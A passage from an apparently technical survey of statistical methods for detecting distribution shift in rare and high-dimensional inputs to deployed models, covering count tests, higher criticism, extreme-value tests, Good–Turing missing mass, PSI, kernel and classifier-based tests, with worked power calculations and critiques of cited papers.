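A user who worries about rare inputs can name a region to watch before seeing any deployment data, or search many regions for one that has changed. Naming the region makes much smaller changes detectable. If the region has null probability π, the number of deployment inputs in it varies by about √(nπ) from sample to sample, and a change of δ in the region's probability moves the expected number by nδ. The earlier limit of about 1/n also applies. Up to constants, the smallest detectable change is therefore

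$$\delta\asymp\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}+\frac1n .$$

For a region with probability 1 in 10,000 and a sample of 100,000 deployment inputs, the smallest change in probability that a test on that region can detect is about 0.00004. With the same sample, an omnibus test over 10,000 equally likely categories has a critical radius of about 0.03, several hundred times larger. But a test on a named region can't detect a change anywhere else.

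### The price of searching

Suppose we divide the input space into 10,000 regions, each with a known probability of 1 in 10,000, and draw 100,000 inputs. Each region should receive 10 on average. In the earlier example with one named region, 19 inputs justified an alarm at the 1% level. If we used that threshold for every region, about 72 would reach it even without a shift, and the busiest would usually contain 24 inputs or more.

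A search therefore needs higher thresholds. The table applies a Bonferroni correction, so that the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 1%, and gives the probability of an alarm in a region whose rate has doubled or tripled:

| Regions searched | Alarm threshold | Rate doubles | Rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 62% | 99% |
| 10 | 22 | 36% | 95% |
| 100 | 25 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 8% | 73% |
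| 10,000 | 29 | 3% | 60% |

A test that searches all 10,000 regions detects a tripling in one of them about as reliably as a test of only the region that changed detects a doubling. With M regions, the smallest detectable change grows only to about √(π ln M/n) + ln M/n, so it is only slightly larger for a long list of regions than for a moderately long one.

A search is better than an omnibus test at detecting a concentrated change. If one region's rate triples, the search detects it 60% of the time, while an omnibus test that sums squared deviations over all 10,000 regions detects it about 2% of the time. The omnibus test is better when the change is spread out. If rates rise by 20% in half of the regions and fall by 20% in the rest, the omnibus statistic increases by 28 standard deviations, but the search detects the change only about 11% of the time.

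Experiments on subgroups show the same pattern. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) describes a data generator that adds noise to one subgroup of a chosen size. Common drift detectors found the change only when the subgroup made up a large fraction of the data. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) presents DriftInspector, which searches many subgroups for changes in a model's performance. When the affected subgroup was small, DriftInspector outperformed detectors that track overall performance.

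### Exact counts

Testing a named region requires only one of the two count tests used earlier, depending on whether the reference rate is known or estimated from a sample. Both tests are exact, meaning the false-alarm rate stays below the chosen level however small the counts are. They assume that inputs are independent, so one user who sends the same unusual query 20 times can set off a false alarm.

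A count test detects a rise or fall in the region's total but misses any change within the region. For images and text, users usually have to define the region with a learned outlier score.

The size of the reference sample matters even more when searching many categories than when testing a single region. Suppose 100,000 categories each have an expected count of 0.1 in deployment, and we want an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. If we know these expected counts, five inputs in any one category justify an alarm. If we have only a reference sample the same size as the deployment sample, it takes 25 deployment inputs in a category that never appears in the reference. With a reference sample ten times as large, it takes seven.

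### Anderson–Darling and Kolmogorov–Smirnov

When the input is a single number, such as a payment amount, the rare values are often at the ends of the range. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Anderson–Darling test over the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when shifts in rare events are critical. The recommendation is an entry in a table of tests, but a calculation can show how large the advantage is.

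The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the largest gap between Fₙ(x), the share of deployment inputs no larger than x, and the null probability F₀(x). The Anderson–Darling statistic averages the squared gaps after dividing each by a term proportional to its variance:

$$A^2=n\int\frac{\big(F_n(x)-F_0(x)\big)^2}{F_0(x)\,\big(1-F_0(x)\big)}\,dF_0(x).$$

The divisor is small near both ends of the range, so a gap there counts for more than an equal gap in the middle.

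Suppose we know the null distribution, and the share of inputs above its 99th percentile rises from 1% to 2%. With 10,000 inputs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects this change about 13% of the time and the Anderson–Darling test about 70%, so Anderson–Darling is the better of the two for a tail of this size. A test that counts the inputs above the 99th percentile detects the change almost every time, because the expected count rises from 100 to 200, or ten standard deviations.

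The advantage disappears for rarer values. Suppose the top 1 in 10,000 values double in frequency and we have 100,000 inputs. Both tests raise an alarm about 1% of the time, which is no better than their false-alarm rate, while a count of those values detects the change 62% of the time.

If probability δ moves into a tail with null probability π, the integral that defines the Anderson–Darling statistic A² increases it by about nδ² ln(1/π). The smallest detectable change is therefore about 1/√(n ln(1/π)), which improves on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's 1/√n by only a logarithmic factor. The count test can detect a change of about √(π/n). The Anderson–Darling test is a reasonable choice when the tail holds at least 1% of the inputs and the user doesn't want to pick a threshold. It has little power against a change in rare values in the middle of the range.

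### Higher criticism

*Higher criticism* also divides each gap by its standard deviation, but it takes the largest result instead of an average, and it compares p-values instead of inputs. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) adapts it to cases where a small, unknown fraction of the categories has changed and no single category provides decisive evidence. Its example is two authors who use a few words at slightly different rates, where those words aren't known in advance.

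The test starts with an exact binomial p-value for each category. This is the probability, if nothing has changed, that the category's inputs would divide between the two samples at least as unevenly as they did. The test then sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, u₍₁₎ to u₍K₎, and calculates

$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_{i\le \gamma K}\ \sqrt K\;\frac{i/K-u_{(i)}}{\sqrt{u_{(i)}\,(1-u_{(i)})}} ,$$

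where γ is typically 5% or 10%. With 100,000 categories, for example, about 100 p-values should fall below 0.001 by chance, give or take 10. If 160 do, the excess is six standard deviations. A Bonferroni correction at the 1% level might find nothing in the same data, because it requires a single p-value below one in ten million.

Donoho and Kipnis calculate how large the changes have to be. They express the number of changed categories as K^(1−b) and let each changed category's expected count move by √(2r ln K) standard deviations, up or down. When expected counts are much larger than ln K, higher criticism succeeds in the limit of large K if r exceeds

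$$\rho(b)=\begin{cases}2b-1, & \tfrac12<b<\tfrac34,\\[2pt] 2\big(1-\sqrt{1-b}\,\big)^2, & \tfrac34\le b<1,\end{cases}$$

and it has no power if r is smaller. A Bonferroni correction, which uses only the smallest p-value, needs r to exceed the lower expression for every b. Translated to 100,000 categories, the limits are:

| Categories that change | Change needed, higher criticism | Change needed, Bonferroni |
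|---|---|---|
| 178 | 1.5 standard deviations | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Higher criticism is therefore most useful when dozens or hundreds of categories change a little. If only a handful change, the simpler Bonferroni search works just as well. If more than about √K categories change, higher criticism succeeds in the limit for any positive r. Knowing the reference distribution halves the required r, so the test can detect changes smaller by a factor of √2.

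These results apply only when expected counts are well above ln K, which is about 12 for 100,000 categories. Many rare categories have lower counts. For counts much lower than ln K, Donoho and Kipnis found a different limit, at which changed categories have to rise from almost nothing to a count proportional to ln K. If 100 of 100,000 categories change, the formula requires about 50 of them to gain nearly three expected inputs each. The other 50 disappear, which the test can hardly detect because they were already so rare. Donoho and Kipnis conjecture that higher criticism is not the best test when expected counts are far below 1.

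They checked both limits in simulations with 100,000 equally likely categories and either 10 million or 10,000 inputs per sample, and the results supported the theory. However, the simulated tests allowed false-alarm rates of 40% to 45%, so the results show where the boundary between success and failure lies, but not how much power a user would have at a practical alarm rate. The user also needs a threshold for HC, which a permutation test can supply when the reference is a sample.

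### How often extremes occur and how large they are

Values above a high threshold, called *exceedances*, may become more frequent, or they may stay equally frequent and become larger. Counting exceedances detects a change in frequency but not in size. Extreme-value statistics provides tests for changes in size.

If the tail follows a Pareto distribution with index β, the probability that a value exceeds x, given that it exceeds the threshold u, is (x/u)^(−β). The logarithm of x/u then has an average of 1/β. The *Hill estimator* is the sample version of this average over the k exceedances:

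$$\hat H=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \ln\frac{X_i}{u}\approx\frac1\beta .$$

The estimate's standard error is about 1/(β√k), where k is the number of exceedances, so its precision depends on k and not on the full sample size. With 100 exceedances in each sample, a test at the 1% level detects a difference only if the two estimates differ by a factor of at least about 1.44. With 1,000 in each, the factor is 1.12.

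Suppose 1% of payments exceed u both before and after deployment, but the tail exponent β falls from 2 to 1.5. Payments above 10u then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,200. A sample of 10,000 payments still has 100 above u on average, so counting those doesn't help detect the change. If the reference distribution is known, a test that counts payments above 10u detects the change 21% of the time. A test based on the Hill estimator, which uses the sizes of all the roughly 100 payments above u, detects it about 73% of the time. If the reference is instead a sample with only 100 payments above u, the Hill test's detection rate falls to about 38%.

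Comparing tail indices depends heavily on the Pareto assumption. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the tail index, but it biases the Hill estimator in finite samples. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) therefore shifts the data until the largest values approximately follow a Pareto distribution, and checks the fit on a plot before comparing two tail indices. Light-tailed data, such as Gaussian measurements, have no positive extreme-value index 1/β to compare.

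A tail-index test also misses some important changes. Equal tail indices mean only that the extreme quantiles of two distributions are proportional, so one distribution's extremes could be twice as large as the other's. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) develops separate tests for equal indices and for equal extreme quantiles. The test for equal quantiles is usually better suited to monitoring, since a difference in either the indices or the extreme quantiles can be a shift.

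Yang (2026), in *Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance-Covariate Independence*, proposes a permutation test of whether the tail index is the same for all values of another variable, while allowing the frequency of extremes to vary. If the tail index is the same, the logarithms of the exceedances, suitably scaled, are approximately independent of that variable. The test measures their dependence on the variable and compares it with the dependence in shuffled data. In French motor-insurance data, the upper quantiles varied with drivers' risk characteristics, but the test did not reject a common tail index. One could use the test to detect shift by letting the variable mark each input as reference or deployment.

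The frequency of extremes also tends to change over time. *Bootstrap-based Inference for Bivariate Heteroscedastic Extremes with a Changing Tail Copula* (2024) allows for this in two series observed together. It gives one test for whether their tails are equally heavy, which lets the frequency of extremes vary in both series, and another for whether that frequency varies in the same way. *High dimensional inference for extreme value indices* (2024) gives a procedure for testing the tail indices of many numerical features together.

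Simulations suggest that such tests can work with modest samples, although their false-alarm rates need checking. *Joint inference on extreme expectiles for multivariate heavy-tailed distributions* (2020) tests whether variables have equal expectiles, which are summaries of the tail that depend on how large the extreme values are. In samples of 1,000, with estimates based on the 50 largest values, the tests had high power when one variable had a different tail index. Most false-alarm rates were below the intended level, but the rate for one version of the test was above it in one simulated model.

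### New kinds of input

A reference sample misses some rare categories by chance, so a test for new kinds of input has to allow for the total probability of the missed categories, called the *missing mass*.

The *Good–Turing estimator* of the missing mass is f₁/m, where f₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once in the reference. If we removed each of the m reference inputs in turn, exactly f₁ of them would have a category that doesn't appear among the rest. The next input should therefore belong to a new category with probability about f₁/m. *NOVA* (2026) emphasises that the estimate applies to another draw from the same distribution. A deployment sample with many more new inputs than the estimate predicts is therefore evidence of a shift. Lam-Weil and colleagues' check on unseen categories uses the same principle but not this formula.

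Suppose the reference and deployment samples each have 100,000 inputs, and 500 categories appear once in the reference and 125 appear twice. The estimated missing mass is 0.5%, so about 500 deployment inputs should belong to categories that the reference missed. The estimate has its own sampling error, which depends on both f₁ and f₂, the number of categories that appear twice. For samples of equal size, the standard deviation of the difference between the observed and predicted counts is about

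$$\sqrt{2\,(f_1+f_2)}\approx 35 .$$

The test for new inputs raises an alarm at the 1% level when there are about 582 of them. It detects a new source about half the time if that source supplies 0.08% of deployment inputs, and 95% of the time if it supplies 0.14%. This test works even if no two of the new inputs are alike, a change that the repeat test would miss. But this test misses changes in how often categories already in the reference occur.

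The Good–Turing estimator is reliable in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.6080/m and 0.6179/m, and that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/m. For 100,000 inputs, the typical error is therefore at most 0.25 percentage points, and in the example it is about 0.03 points. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) reports simulations with 100 categories in which the estimates stayed close to the true missing mass under both a uniform and a geometric distribution.

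Small relative error is harder to achieve. According to *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), the estimator fails to achieve it for geometric distributions, whose probabilities shrink by a constant factor from one category to the next. Only a few categories then appear exactly once, so f₁ might be 0 in one sample and 3 in another. The estimator succeeds when the tail is heavier, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof of this for tails that resemble a power law. The estimator therefore works best when there are many rare categories, which is also when it is most needed.

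A guarantee that holds for every distribution requires a higher threshold. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a bound of e^(−mt²) on the probability that the missing mass exceeds its average by t or more. For m = 100,000 and a probability of 1%, t is about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the missing mass in the example.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to categories that appear fewer than τ times in the reference. They define the *blind-spot mass* as the total probability of these categories,

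$$B_m(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf 1\{N_m(x)<\tau\},$$

where N_m(x) is the number of times that category x appears. For τ = 1 this is the missing mass. Pal and colleagues present it as a complement to shift detection, because it is a property of the reference that a user can estimate before deployment. A large value doesn't indicate a shift. It warns that the system has had little data for a large share of the inputs it will meet.

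Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for τ = 5, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. These figures depend heavily on how finely one divides the inputs. In one sensor dataset of 1,533 short recordings, adding tilt and intensity to the activity labels increased the number of categories from 14 to 78 and raised the estimate. They calculated these results from observed shares instead of the Good–Turing formula. Observed shares give every category missing from the sample a probability of zero, so the blind-spot mass at τ = 1 would always be zero under this method.

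### The population stability index and other divergences

If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in the reference and deployment samples, the population stability index (PSI) is

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} .$$

By convention, a population stability index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher requires action. Ba criticises these cut-offs because they ignore the sample sizes and the number of categories. With 10 categories and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the correct threshold is 0.338 for two samples of 100 inputs and 0.034 for two samples of 1,000. By the χ² approximation, the 0.10 cut-off gives a false alarm about 83% of the time with the smaller samples and almost never with the larger ones.

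In one of Ba's examples, a bank's chatbot receives 5,000 requests in each of two weeks, and the share of questions about account balances rises from 25% to 33%. The PSI is 0.036, which counts as little change. The properly scaled statistic is about 90, well above the threshold of 9.5.

The cut-offs are especially unsuitable for rare inputs. If a category rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the PSI is only about 0.046. A user who relies on the 0.10 cut-off would ignore the change, no matter how much data they had.

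Ba recommends the *G-test* for deciding whether a shift has occurred. This is the likelihood ratio test for two samples. It compares the counts Rᵢ and Xᵢ in the reference and deployment samples with the counts R̂ᵢ and X̂ᵢ that one would expect if both samples followed their pooled distribution:

$$G=2\sum_i\Big(R_i\ln\frac{R_i}{\hat R_i}+X_i\ln\frac{X_i}{\hat X_i}\Big).$$

If nothing has changed, G has the same approximate χ² distribution as the scaled PSI. The proof assumes that the number of categories stays fixed while the samples grow, and the usual rule of thumb requires an expected count of at least 5 in every category. By that rule, a category with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs 50,000 inputs in each sample.

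Even then, the G-test is an omnibus test, so it spreads its power over all categories. Suppose there are 20 categories and the expected count in one of them doubles from 10 to 20. This adds about 3.4 to the test statistic, which averages 19 without a shift and must exceed 36 to raise an alarm at the 1% level. A separate count test for the rare category would be much more likely to detect the change.

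The PSI is undefined if a category appears in only one sample. Some users set that category's term to zero, which discards the evidence that a new kind of input has arrived. Others merge categories until none is empty. Ba suggests using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each sample with the average of the two and stays finite. The G-test also remains defined, since a zero count adds nothing to the statistic. But the χ² approximation fails when expected counts are small, so such data require an exact or simulated threshold.

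Ba also asks whether a different divergence would be more sensitive to a change in a rare category. The comparison is between the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), and the Rényi divergence of order 2, ln Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ, which gives more weight to large increases in small categories. The simulation uses five categories and 1,000 inputs in each sample, and the drift affects one category with a reference probability of 0.05. It measures the size of the drift in nats, the unit of these divergences when they use natural logarithms:

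| Size of the drift | Reported power, Kullback–Leibler | Reported power, Rényi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 16% | 31% |
| 0.05 nats | 51% | 78% |
| 0.10 nats | 94% | 99% |

These results are weak evidence for using Rényi-2 on rare inputs. A category with probability 0.05 is not very rare, since about 50 of the 1,000 reference inputs should belong to it. The two tests also lack a controlled false-alarm rate because, as Ba acknowledges, their variance formula fails when the distributions are equal. The simulation also contradicts Ba's practical guidelines, which recommend Rényi divergences of order below 1 for drift in rare categories.

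The reported power also seems far too low. A drift of 0.02 nats corresponds to a rise from 5% to about 10%. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, an ordinary comparison of two proportions detects that rise about 99% of the time at the 5% significance level. If the user knows which category to watch, counting its inputs is simpler and more reliable than choosing a divergence.

### Matching the test to the change

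No single test covers all of these changes. A user who runs several has to divide the allowed false-alarm probability among them, so it helps to decide which changes matter before choosing tests.

| Change in rare inputs | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A region named in advance becomes more or less common | Exact count test | Ignores all other inputs |
| A few unknown categories change a lot | Count test for each category, with a Bonferroni correction | Needs a larger change than for a named region |
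| Dozens or hundreds of unknown categories change a little | Higher criticism | Works best with expected counts well above ln K |
| More values fall in the top or bottom few percent of a range | Anderson–Darling test | Little power for much rarer values |
| Extreme values become more frequent | Count above a high threshold | Misses changes in their size |
| Extreme values become larger | Comparison of Hill estimates or extreme quantiles | Needs a Pareto-like tail and enough exceedances |
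| New kinds of input arrive | Count of unseen categories, compared with Good–Turing | Misses changes in known categories |
| The tail as a whole grows or shrinks | Total count in the tail | Misses rearrangements within it |
| A few rare inputs appear over and over | Repeat test | Needs strong concentration |
| Probability moves between unknown categories too rare to repeat | None that uses only the inputs | Needs more data or a named region |

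## Images, text and other high-dimensional inputs

Most of the tests described so far need a list of categories, a single measurement or a region that somebody can describe. Images and text rarely provide any of these. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a system may never receive the same photograph twice.

For a Lipschitz density on a bounded region, the critical radius shrinks like n^(−2/(4+D)), so the guarantees become very weak when the number of dimensions D is large. The table sets L, the effective width and all constants to 1:

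| Dimensions D | Radius at n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 6 times |
| 10 | 0.14 | 128 times |
| 100 | 0.77 | about 5 quadrillion times |

In 100 dimensions, a smooth change in the distribution could move more than a third of the probability and still go undetected by every test, because too few inputs land in the same region to reveal it. Cutting each of the 100 axes in half gives about 10³⁰ cells, and a million evenly spread inputs would almost never share one.

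Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar, so real images occupy only part of the space of possible pixel values. Rabanser and colleagues found that 32 combinations of pixels explained roughly 80% of the variance in a standard set of small photographs. But even with D = 32, the formula gives a radius of 0.46 at a million inputs.

### Smoothness for text and embeddings

The Lipschitz condition requires a distance between inputs, but two pieces of text have no natural distance between them. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, point out that text has no known true distribution either, so any measure of shift has to use a proxy. The common proxy is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input. Inputs with similar meanings tend to have nearby embeddings.

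For embeddings, smoothness would mean that one prompt can't become much more common unless prompts with nearby embeddings do too. This is plausible when users take up a new topic, but much less so when a program sends the same wording thousands of times. Seegmiller and Preum found repetitive, template-like prompts among heavy users of a chatbot. There is also no obvious way to choose L. Even with a suitable L, the rate would be of little use because embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

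### Reducing each input to a score

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) say in *Combine and Conquer* that testing directly in a continuous, high-dimensional space is unfeasible. They use the standard remedy of reducing each input to a single score, such as a classifier's confidence in its answer, and running a two-sample test on the scores. Other methods reduce each input to a short vector.

Reducing inputs to scores before testing doesn't cause extra false alarms if we fix the reduction in advance, because inputs with the same distribution also have scores with the same distribution. But the test can lose power, because a reduction can never increase the total variation distance between two distributions and can shrink it to zero.

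Suppose a filter scores every prompt for how harmful it looks. In the reference data, 1 prompt in 10,000 is in Welsh, and in deployment the rate is 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 prompts, the expected number in Welsh rises from 10 to 100, which a test that counts Welsh prompts would easily detect. But if the filter gives Welsh prompts the same distribution of scores as other prompts, the overall distribution of scores doesn't change. A test on the scores then raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate, however much data we collect.

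Suppose instead that the filter gives every additional Welsh prompt a score above 0.9, as it does for 5% of reference prompts. The expected number of such scores rises from 5,000 to about 5,086, with a standard deviation of 69. Even if we know the reference rate exactly, a test at the 1% level that counts scores above 0.9 detects the increase only about 14% of the time. A score helps detect a rare change only if it gives the affected inputs values that few reference inputs have.

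Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a reduction can hide a shift completely, but speculate that this is very unlikely unless an adversary causes it. Their argument is more convincing for a change that affects most inputs than for one that affects a few, because the scores of a few changed inputs can easily go unnoticed among ordinary scores.

A shift that leaves one score unchanged may still affect another, so using several scores lowers the risk of missing it. Dadalto and colleagues combine 14 scores. They convert each score to a p-value, which is the share of reference inputs with a score at least as low, and then merge the p-values, correcting for their correlation.

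### Classifier outputs

*Black-box shift detection* uses the outputs of the classifier that is already in service. Rabanser and colleagues credit the method to Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), who showed when it is enough to test the classifier's predictions. Suppose the proportions of the true classes change, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. The deployment probability of predicting class i is then

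$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j p(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,q(y=j).$$

The conditional probabilities on the right form the classifier's confusion matrix. If this matrix is invertible, different mixes of classes produce different mixes of predictions, so any change in the class mix can be detected from the predictions with enough samples.

A change in the frequency of a rare class may take a very long time to show in a classifier's predictions. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 belongs to the class, and the classifier recognises every one but also wrongly assigns 1% of other inputs to it. Among 100,000 inputs, the classifier should predict the rare class about 1,010 times. If the class doubles in frequency, the expected count rises by about 10, which is less than a third of the count's standard deviation.

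A popular version uses the classifier's *softmax outputs*, the probabilities it assigns to each class. It runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's probability and applies a Bonferroni correction. It can also respond to changes within a class if they affect the classifier's confidence.

### Kernel tests

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole vectors. A *kernel* k gives any two inputs a similarity, which is usually 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If x and x′ are independent reference inputs and y and y′ are independent deployment inputs, then

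$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')+\mathbb E\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy is zero when the two distributions are equal, and positive otherwise for suitable kernels, including the Gaussian. A kernel two-sample test estimates it from the two samples and sets the threshold by permutation. The scale of the Gaussian kernel is usually set from the median distance between inputs.

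MMD responds weakly to rare changes. If a fraction q of deployment inputs comes from a new source, MMD² equals q² times its value for a complete switch to that source. When both samples have n inputs, the chance variation of the MMD² estimate is of order 1/n, so the smallest detectable q is of order 1/√n. With 10,000 inputs this is about 1%, ignoring a constant that depends on the kernel and the source. If the new source's inputs fall in a region named in advance, where no input could fall without a shift, a test that checks that region would detect the source at q = 0.1% almost every time with the same sample size.

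Kernel and distance tests also lose power as dimensions are added if the change affects only a few of them, as Kamulete (2022) notes in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*.

### Classifiers trained to separate the samples

A *classifier two-sample test* trains a new classifier to tell reference inputs from deployment inputs. It uses half of each sample for training and the other half to measure accuracy. If nothing has changed, the expected accuracy is 50%, and a binomial test checks whether the observed accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

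The separate half is essential when inputs have many dimensions. If there are more dimensions than data points, a linear classifier can almost always separate two samples perfectly, even when both come from the same distribution. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found a related problem when using a linear classifier to estimate how much more common each input had become. For three of four safety classifiers, the linear classifier separated the embeddings so completely that the estimates were uninformative. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions improved the results for the one type of shift Leong tested it on.

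Accuracy is a poor statistic for detecting rare changes. With samples of equal size, even the best possible classifier has an accuracy of only ½ + ε/4. If 1% of deployment inputs come from a source unlike anything in the reference, ε is 0.02 and the accuracy is 50.5%. A binomial test at the 1% level then needs about 54,000 held-out inputs for a 50% chance of an alarm, yet a sample of 300 deployment inputs has a 95% chance of containing at least one from the new source. The test needs so many inputs because accuracy gives equal weight to all of them, and 99% of the deployment inputs look just like the reference.

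We can instead look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment. Rabanser and colleagues use these to show a user what has changed. They also suggest having an expert label some of them and checking the system's answers against the labels, which can help show whether the shift is harmful.

### *Failing Loudly*

In their 2019 version of *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed part of a class, and made small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. For most of these changes, they varied the strength and the share of images affected, from 10% to 100%. Each test had a false-alarm level of 5%, and they averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

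The table gives the share of simulated shifts that some of the tests detected, by the number of deployment images:

| Representation and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Softmax outputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
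| Untrained neural network, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |

The experiments used MMD on at most 1,000 deployment images because the computation it needs grows quickly with sample size. Testing softmax outputs one class at a time worked best overall, even for shifts that violated the assumption that inputs within each class stay the same.

Detection was much worse when the shift affected fewer images. When it affected all of them, the softmax method detected 64% of shifts with 100 images and 86% with 10,000. When it affected a tenth of them, the method detected 25% and 66%. So even with 10,000 images, about 1,000 of which had changed, it missed about a third of the shifts. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when few images change. They didn't test shifts affecting less than a tenth of the images, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about shifts that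 affect one input in a thousand.

The tests also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be interchangeable. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The difference didn't harm the classifier, so the alarm was statistically correct but of no practical use.

### Disagreement and coverage

Two later methods look for shifts that are likely to matter to the model. *Detectron*, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tests how easily a second model can disagree with the first:

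1. Train new classifiers on the original labelled data, and reward them for disagreeing with the deployed model on the deployment inputs.
2. Train another set in the same way, but with fresh reference inputs in place of the deployment inputs.
3. Raise an alarm if the first set manages to disagree much more often than the second.

With n deployment inputs, the reward for each disagreement is 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than one correct answer on the original data. A classifier that has learned the training data well must also agree on deployment inputs similar to that data, but the data places few limits on its answers to very different inputs.

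Ginsberg and colleagues prove that extra disagreement on inputs the new classifiers haven't seen implies a shift. In practice, they train and measure on the same inputs to avoid splitting a small sample, so the proof doesn't cover their test. They report better detection than existing methods, particularly with as few as ten deployment inputs. The result with ten inputs can only apply to shifts that affect a large share of inputs, since ten draws would usually miss anything rare.

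Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, use a classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers. They use the reference sample to calculate bounds on coverage at several thresholds, assuming nothing has changed, and then check whether coverage on each window of recent inputs stays within those bounds. These checks don't need the reference sample, which they report reduces computing time by five orders of magnitude. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they also report better detection overall than MMD and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. However, the method uses only the model's confidence, so it can't detect new inputs that the model misclassifies with ordinary confidence.

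### Testing whether inputs have become more unusual

Kamulete argues that tests of equality raise too many alarms over harmless differences, and proposes *D-SOS*, a test that raises an alarm only if the deployment data is worse than the reference sample. The user chooses an outlier score that is higher for worse inputs, such as how isolated an input is, how uncertain the model is about it or, if labels are available, how large the model's error is.

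The test statistic is a weighted area under the ROC curve. The ordinary area is the probability that a random deployment input has a higher score than a random reference input. Let C(s) be the share of deployment inputs that score above s, F₀(s) the share of reference inputs that score no higher than s, and Uᵢ the value of F₀ at the score of deployment input i. The weighted version is

$$T=\int C(s)\,F_0(s)^2\,dF_0(s)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{U_i^3}{3}.$$

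In the sum on the right, a deployment input with the median reference score contributes 1/24, and one with a score above every reference score contributes 1/3, eight times as much. Without the weights, the second input would contribute only twice as much as the first. T averages 1/12 if nothing has changed, and a permutation test can supply the threshold.

This weighting emphasises unusual inputs, but it gives the top 0.01% of scores almost the same weight as the top 1%. Suppose we know the reference distribution of scores, and the share of inputs scoring above its 99th percentile doubles. With 10,000 inputs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a normal approximation gives D-SOS a power of about 60%, similar to the Anderson–Darling test in the earlier example. If instead the top 1 in 10,000 scores double in frequency and we have 100,000 inputs, the power is barely above 1%. Counting the highest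 scores would work far better in both cases.

In simulations, Kamulete compared D-SOS with two tests of equality on samples of 400 to 1,600 inputs with 4 to 16 dimensions, repeating each setting 500 times. The permutation version of D-SOS did better than a classifier two-sample test in 60 of 144 settings and was practically equal in the rest. Another version of D-SOS did better than the energy test, which resembles MMD, in 37 settings, worse in 26 and about the same in 81. The energy test did better when 1% to 4% of deployment inputs came from a group missing from the reference, which is the simulated shift closest to a change in rare inputs. Kamulete attributes this to D-SOS's use of ranks, which limit the influence of extreme values.

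Whether a test set counts as worse also depends on the choice of score. In a small example with measurements of iris flowers, Kamulete put the most typical flowers in the test set. The test set was not worse by a score based on isolation, but it was by scores based on the model's errors and uncertainty, because many typical flowers lie close to the boundary between two species.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

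Recent papers still use many of the same tests. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies general-purpose models for tables of data, includes black-box shift detection, MMD and a classifier two-sample test among its baselines. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also includes a version of MMD that learns its kernel from the data to increase power.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results on different representations of the same inputs. The choice of software may also affect the results, so *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares implementations of the same test on satellite images.

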